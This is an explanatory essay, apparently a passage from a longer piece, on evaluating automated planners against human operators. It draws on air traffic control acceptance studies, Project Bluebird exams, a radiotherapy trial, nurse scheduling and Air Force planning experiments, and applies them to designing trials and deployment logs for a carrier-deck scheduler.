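| The controller's own solution | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 4.9 seconds |
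| A colleague's solution | 145 of 256 (56.6%) | 5.9 seconds |

This supports Michini and How's argument that operators will follow a planner more readily if it schedules as they do. But the controllers rejected their own solutions 64 times. If a perfect imitation gets 75% acceptance, an engineer shouldn't treat 100% as the target, or assume that every rejected plan differed from the operator's own. The controllers also accepted more than half of their colleagues' solutions, so an operator may accept a plan that differs from their own.

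The 75% figure is specific to this experiment. The researchers told the controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred, which probably led to more rejections. Some of the "own" advice was also an average of several earlier solutions rather than an exact copy.

Traffic levels affected acceptance almost as much as the source of the advice did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advice in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suggests that under time pressure they did not fully evaluate the advice. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean that the planner solves problems as the operator would, or that the operator is too busy to check its advice.

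### Consistent about what?

Controllers may have rejected their own solutions because they don't always solve a problem the same way. In *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*, Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015) gave five Swedish controllers and nine trainees the same conflict four times, mixed with other scenarios. Two aircraft were approaching the same point at right angles and at the same speed, so neither was the obvious one to turn. Eight of the 14 participants chose one aircraft twice and the other twice.

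Despite this apparent inconsistency, Westin, Borst and Hilburn found in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* that most participants usually sent the aircraft they had chosen the same way, either behind the other one or in front of it. Seven participants chose "behind" at least three times out of four, four chose "in front" at least three times, and three were evenly split.

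A test of whether a planner decides as an operator would has to specify which parts of a decision count. If the planner must turn the same aircraft as the controller did, the test will penalise it over a choice that many controllers make almost arbitrarily. On the carrier deck, a handler might not care which of two identical aircraft launches first but always insist that the aircraft with less fuel lands first. An engineer can identify such preferences by showing the handler the same cases more than once, and then score the planner only on the choices the handler makes consistently.

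Controllers who are each consistent in their own judgments can still disagree with one another. Some prefer to pass behind and others prefer to pass in front, so a planner could please both groups only by adapting to each.

### Personal, shared or optimised advice

Westin, Borst and colleagues later tried such adaptation in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. In their study, 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden each solved 36 conflicts by hand, and the researchers analysed data from 32 of the controllers. Some weeks later, the controllers received three kinds of advice. One matched their own habits and another matched the group's. The third came from a reinforcement learning program that used no data from controllers and was designed to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

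The researchers had hoped to train a separate model on each controller's decisions, but 36 decisions were too few for this to work well. Instead, they looked for patterns in each controller's solutions and based the personal advice on those. A handler's personal reward function might be just as hard to learn from a short log.

Controllers could accept the advice, adjust it slightly or change it substantially, and those in Sweden could also reject it. The table shows, for one of the two scenarios, how far their final solutions departed from the separation the advice aimed for. A smaller number means they changed the advice less.

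| Advice | Average change in Italy | Average change in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 1.62 nautical miles | 0.70 nautical miles |
| Group | 1.52 nautical miles | 1.45 nautical miles |
| Optimised | 0.54 nautical miles | 2.02 nautical miles |

The optimised advice needed the least change in Italy and the most in Sweden. One likely reason is that the program's target separation between aircraft was 6.6 nautical miles in the Italian version and 10.7 in the Swedish one. The program also gave its advice much earlier in Italy. Controllers whose usual margin was close to the program's generally responded better to its advice.

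An apparent preference for human-like plans may depend largely on a single number, which an engineer could let operators set. Westin and colleagues suggest this for separation. On the deck, that number might be the fuel level at which a returning aircraft moves up the landing order.

The researchers also varied how much explanation the display gave. More explanation did not raise acceptance overall, and controllers who preferred a different margin tended to like the optimised advice less when they could see its objective. This may be because the explanation helped them judge the advice.

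### Marking software like a trainee

Project Bluebird tests whether an automated controller is competent, which none of these experiments did. The project, a partnership between the British air traffic service NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, gives software the practical exams that trainee controllers take. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The software handles three 30-minute exercises that its developers have not used for practice. Instructors grade each skill on a four-point scale and write down their evidence, and a certified assessor then decides whether each skill is satisfactory.

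The first two programs tested with the exam were Hawk, which follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon, which uses an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient routes. Neither program had learned from demonstrations.

| Program and date | Skills passed | Skills failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
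| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

The safety grades show that expert judges can find risks that a count of accidents misses. Neither program let aircraft get closer than the legal minimum. But trainees must learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, and the assessor found six cases in which Hawk had failed to do this. Nothing went wrong in those cases, but a slow pilot or a change in the wind could have made them dangerous.

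The written reasons were useful too. After the first exam, the assessor noted that Hawk's plans were short-term and that some aircraft had left the sector at the wrong height. The developers changed the program to look for conflicts earlier and prioritize exit heights, and both grades improved. But both rounds seem to have used the same three exercises, so some of the improvement may be specific to them.

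To check the grading, at least seven instructors independently marked each of 19 recorded runs, some performed by trainees and some by software. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. That is enough agreement to make the grades meaningful, but too little to rely on one instructor. Instructors graded the software's runs as consistently as the trainees' runs.

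The exam also rewards the methods the college teaches. Carvell and colleagues explain that Hawk scored higher on controlling partly because its techniques were more recognisable, whereas Falcon searched for highly optimised routes. Falcon's lower grade may partly reflect an unfamiliar style.

### Choosing for a real patient

In a trial at Toronto's University Health Network, McIntosh and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2021) had software and human planners prepare competing radiotherapy plans for patients with prostate cancer. A radiotherapy plan determines how much radiation reaches the tumour and the healthy tissue around it. Doctors chose between the plans without knowing which was which, first in a simulation with 50 past cases and then for patients awaiting treatment.

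According to Hospital Healthcare, the doctors chose the machine's plan 72% of the time overall. They chose it 83% of the time in the simulation and 61% of the time when the choice affected a patient's treatment. If the setting made no difference, a drop at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (p = 0.02).

McIntosh and colleagues could not fully explain the change. Doctors may distrust machines when a patient's health is at stake, but they weren't told which plan the machine had made, so distrust could explain the change only if they could guess. They may also have examined the plans more carefully, or the human planners may have done better work for patients who were about to be treated. The patients themselves may have been different. In UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it*, members of the team caution against assuming that laboratory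 results will carry over to the clinic.

The two phases were probably about equal in size, since 72% is halfway between 83% and 61%. With about 50 patients, the 95% interval for the 61% runs from 47% to 73%. Because that interval includes 50%, the machine's plans may have been no more popular than the human ones in real use, although the simulation suggested a strong preference for them.

A carrier crew can't easily repeat this trial with real aircraft. An easier intermediate step is a shadow trial, in which the planner receives live information but has no control. Aerospace America describes Project Bluebird's plan to run such an experiment in 2026 with real-time air traffic. A shadow trial tests the planner under real conditions, but the judges know their choice will have no effect, so the trial may miss whatever changed the doctors' preferences.

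### Nurses who received bad advice

In the trials so far, most of the plans were reasonable, so operators who approved everything would have looked like competent judges. Gombolay and colleagues avoided this problem by including bad recommendations. They trained their apprenticeship scheduler, which learns to choose tasks as an expert does, on decisions by the nurses who run a labour ward. As each simulated patient arrived, the software recommended a ward, a bed and a nurse. The nurse using the software either accepted the recommendation or made a different assignment.

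| Recommendation | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 114 | 15 |
| Low quality | 15 | 112 |

The nurses accepted 88% of the good advice and rejected 88% of the bad, so they were good at telling the two apart. Their overall acceptance rate was 50%, and readers who saw only that figure might have concluded that the nurses distrusted the software.

The gap between the two acceptance rates, 77 percentage points here, is more informative than either rate alone, because an operator who accepts everything or rejects everything has a gap of zero. However, the gap depends on how obvious the mistakes are. Almost anyone would reject a plan that puts two patients in one bed, but it takes more skill to notice that a plan leaves no experienced nurse free for an emergency. The patients were simulated, so the study shows that the nurses recognised advice they considered good, but not that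 following it would have improved care.

### The Air Force's planning contests

The US Air Force has run a series of experiments called DASH, in which companies' software and military staff work on the same battle-planning problems. In the second, the software helped to choose which weapon should attack each target. Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. However, Breaking Defense (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that software had produced plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that not all of the plans would work.

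Generating solutions quickly is less valuable if somebody has to check them all. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. One program's recommendations were valid 70% of the time. At that rate, about 90 of the 300 solutions would be invalid, and checking all 300 at one a minute would take five hours.

The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third experiment, held in 2025, the best software produced a plan in less than a minute, and 97% of its plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

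The software's figure is for the best of several tools, and the scenario was a complex one of a kind that Air Force training does not usually cover, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The figures therefore don't compare typical software with typical staff work. Picking the best tool afterwards makes the software look better than it typically is. If five tools each produced viable plans 85% of the time and submitted 30 plans each, luck alone would typically give the best one about 92%. Luck can't explain a gap of 49 points, but the staff's lack of practice might explain part of it. It also matters who decided which plans were viable, and whether they knew which ones the machines had made.

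The best comparison for a planner that advises people is between people who have the software and people who don't. Air University reports that the final demonstrations in the second experiment made this comparison and measured the speed, quantity and quality of the results.

### Trusted people who disagree

All these comparisons assume that somebody can recognise a good plan. In battlefield triage, where medics must decide whom to treat first, experienced people may disagree and no answer is clearly right. The Pentagon's research agency announced a programme called In the Moment for such cases (DARPA, 2022). Its manager, Matt Turek, said the usual evaluations don't work because they require people to agree on the correct outcome.

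The programme instead looks for attributes that distinguish one trusted decision-maker from another and measures how closely an algorithm matches those attributes. For example, one carrier handler might delay launches to protect an aircraft that is low on fuel, while another accepts more risk to meet deadlines. Both could be good handlers, and a planner could resemble either. Turek (2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the algorithm. This is a stricter test than asking people whether they like a plan, because the person delegating gives up control of decisions they haven't seen.

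DARPA (2023) assigned different contractors to describe decision-makers, build algorithms and run the evaluation, so that no company would evaluate its own work. Kitware, one of the companies building the algorithms, claims in its own summary, *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, that its software matched people on several attributes in the first phase and earned higher trust ratings than baseline models. The second phase began in April 2025, and Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) reports that it extends the work to cybersecurity.

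Even a well-validated alignment score would only show whose decisions the planner's decisions resemble. Handlers may prefer to delegate to software that weighs risk as they do, just as the Shannon controllers preferred their own solutions, but that preference doesn't make their attitude to risk right.

### Does approval measure quality?

Operators may approve plans because they look familiar, or because they have stopped checking, and the air traffic experiments support both suspicions. The Shannon controllers' acceptance rate was 18 points higher when the advice was their own, although all the advice solved the conflict. In a later test by Westin and colleagues, five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 recommendations, and two participants admitted accepting advice they disagreed with. One controller wrote that there was no reason to distrust the suggestions.

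Westin also warns that personalised software can gain trust regardless of how well it performs. A company could make a poor planner more popular by designing it to copy customers' habits.

But familiarity can be useful. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) points out that optimised flight paths often look erratic to controllers and are harder to put into standard radio instructions. A controller who rejects such a path may be avoiding a misunderstanding with the pilot. A carrier handler may prefer a familiar plan because the crew can carry it out with less explanation.

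An engineer can measure the two influences separately by varying them separately. Suppose handlers judge four kinds of plan and accept them at these invented rates:

| Style of plan | Sound plans accepted | Flawed plans accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 70% |
| Unfamiliar | 65% | 40% |

A flaw lowers acceptance by 25 points, and an unfamiliar style lowers it by 30. These handlers therefore respond more to style than to safety, and they accept most of the dangerous plans that look normal. In a trial with only familiar sound plans and unfamiliar flawed ones, they would have accepted 95% of the sound plans and 40% of the flawed ones, and their judgment would have wrongly appeared excellent.

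To create a familiar flawed plan, the engineer could take a handler's schedule and remove one necessary refuelling. The flaws should range from obvious to subtle. Evidence other than the judges' opinion, such as a higher crash rate over thousands of simulated missions, has to establish that they are flaws. Otherwise, the trial would only test whether handlers agree with each other. The flawed plans should also be tested in a simulator, where accepting one does no harm.

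### Designing the trial

Several other precautions make the answers easier to interpret.

The judges should not be able to tell which plan came from the machine, so both plans should appear in the same format and after the same delay. A plan that arrives in five seconds obviously came from a computer. The engineer can then ask the judges to guess which plan was the machine's. Random guessing would get 60 or more of 100 right only about 3% of the time, so a score that high suggests that something is revealing the source.

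Trials can also measure whether operators are biased by who they think made a plan. Westin and colleagues told controllers in some runs that the advice came from a person and in others that it came from automation. The solutions were the same in both conditions, but the controllers rated the "human" ones as slightly safer and closer to their own. With so few participants, this is only a hint of bias. A larger trial could put different labels on identical plans and compare acceptance.

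Operators who approve almost every plan reveal little about what they want, but asking them to choose between two plans makes them state a preference. They should also say whether each plan is acceptable, since the better of the two may still be dangerous.

**Operators' reasons are more useful when someone can check them.** Controllers often struggle to explain a solution beyond saying that it is obvious or makes sense. A handler who objects to a plan could predict its consequence, for example that the third aircraft will land with less than ten minutes of fuel. The engineer can then run the plan in the simulator and see how often this happens. The objection is probably about quality if the prediction usually comes true, but habit is a more likely explanation if it rarely does.

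### Keeping a record after deployment

Once operators use the planner in earnest, every change they make to a plan is evidence. A useful log would record:

- the situation and the planner's full suggestion;
- whether the operator accepted it, adjusted it or replaced it, and by how much;
- how long the operator took and how busy the deck was;
- the operator's reason, in a few words;
- what happened afterwards.

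An override doesn't always mean that the planner was wrong. Suppose 5% of a planner's plans are flawed, and handlers are as good at judging them as the nurses were. Of 1,000 plans, handlers would reject about 110 sound ones and 44 flawed ones, so roughly 70% of the overrides would be of sound plans. They would also accept about six flawed plans. Engineers wouldn't find these by reviewing overrides, so they also need to examine a random sample of accepted plans.

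A falling override rate is also ambiguous, because the planner may have improved or the handlers may have stopped checking its plans. If overrides fall mainly when the deck is busy, and the plans accepted then turn out no better than those accepted at quiet times, the handlers are probably too rushed to check. Regular simulator sessions that include flawed plans would test this more directly, because handlers who have become complacent will accept more of the flawed plans than they used to.

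The log can't show what would have happened if the handler had followed a rejected plan, so the engineer has to estimate this in the simulator. If the planner later learns from the log, the engineer should keep accepted suggestions separate from decisions that handlers made themselves. Otherwise, the planner will treat its own suggestions as evidence of what handlers want.
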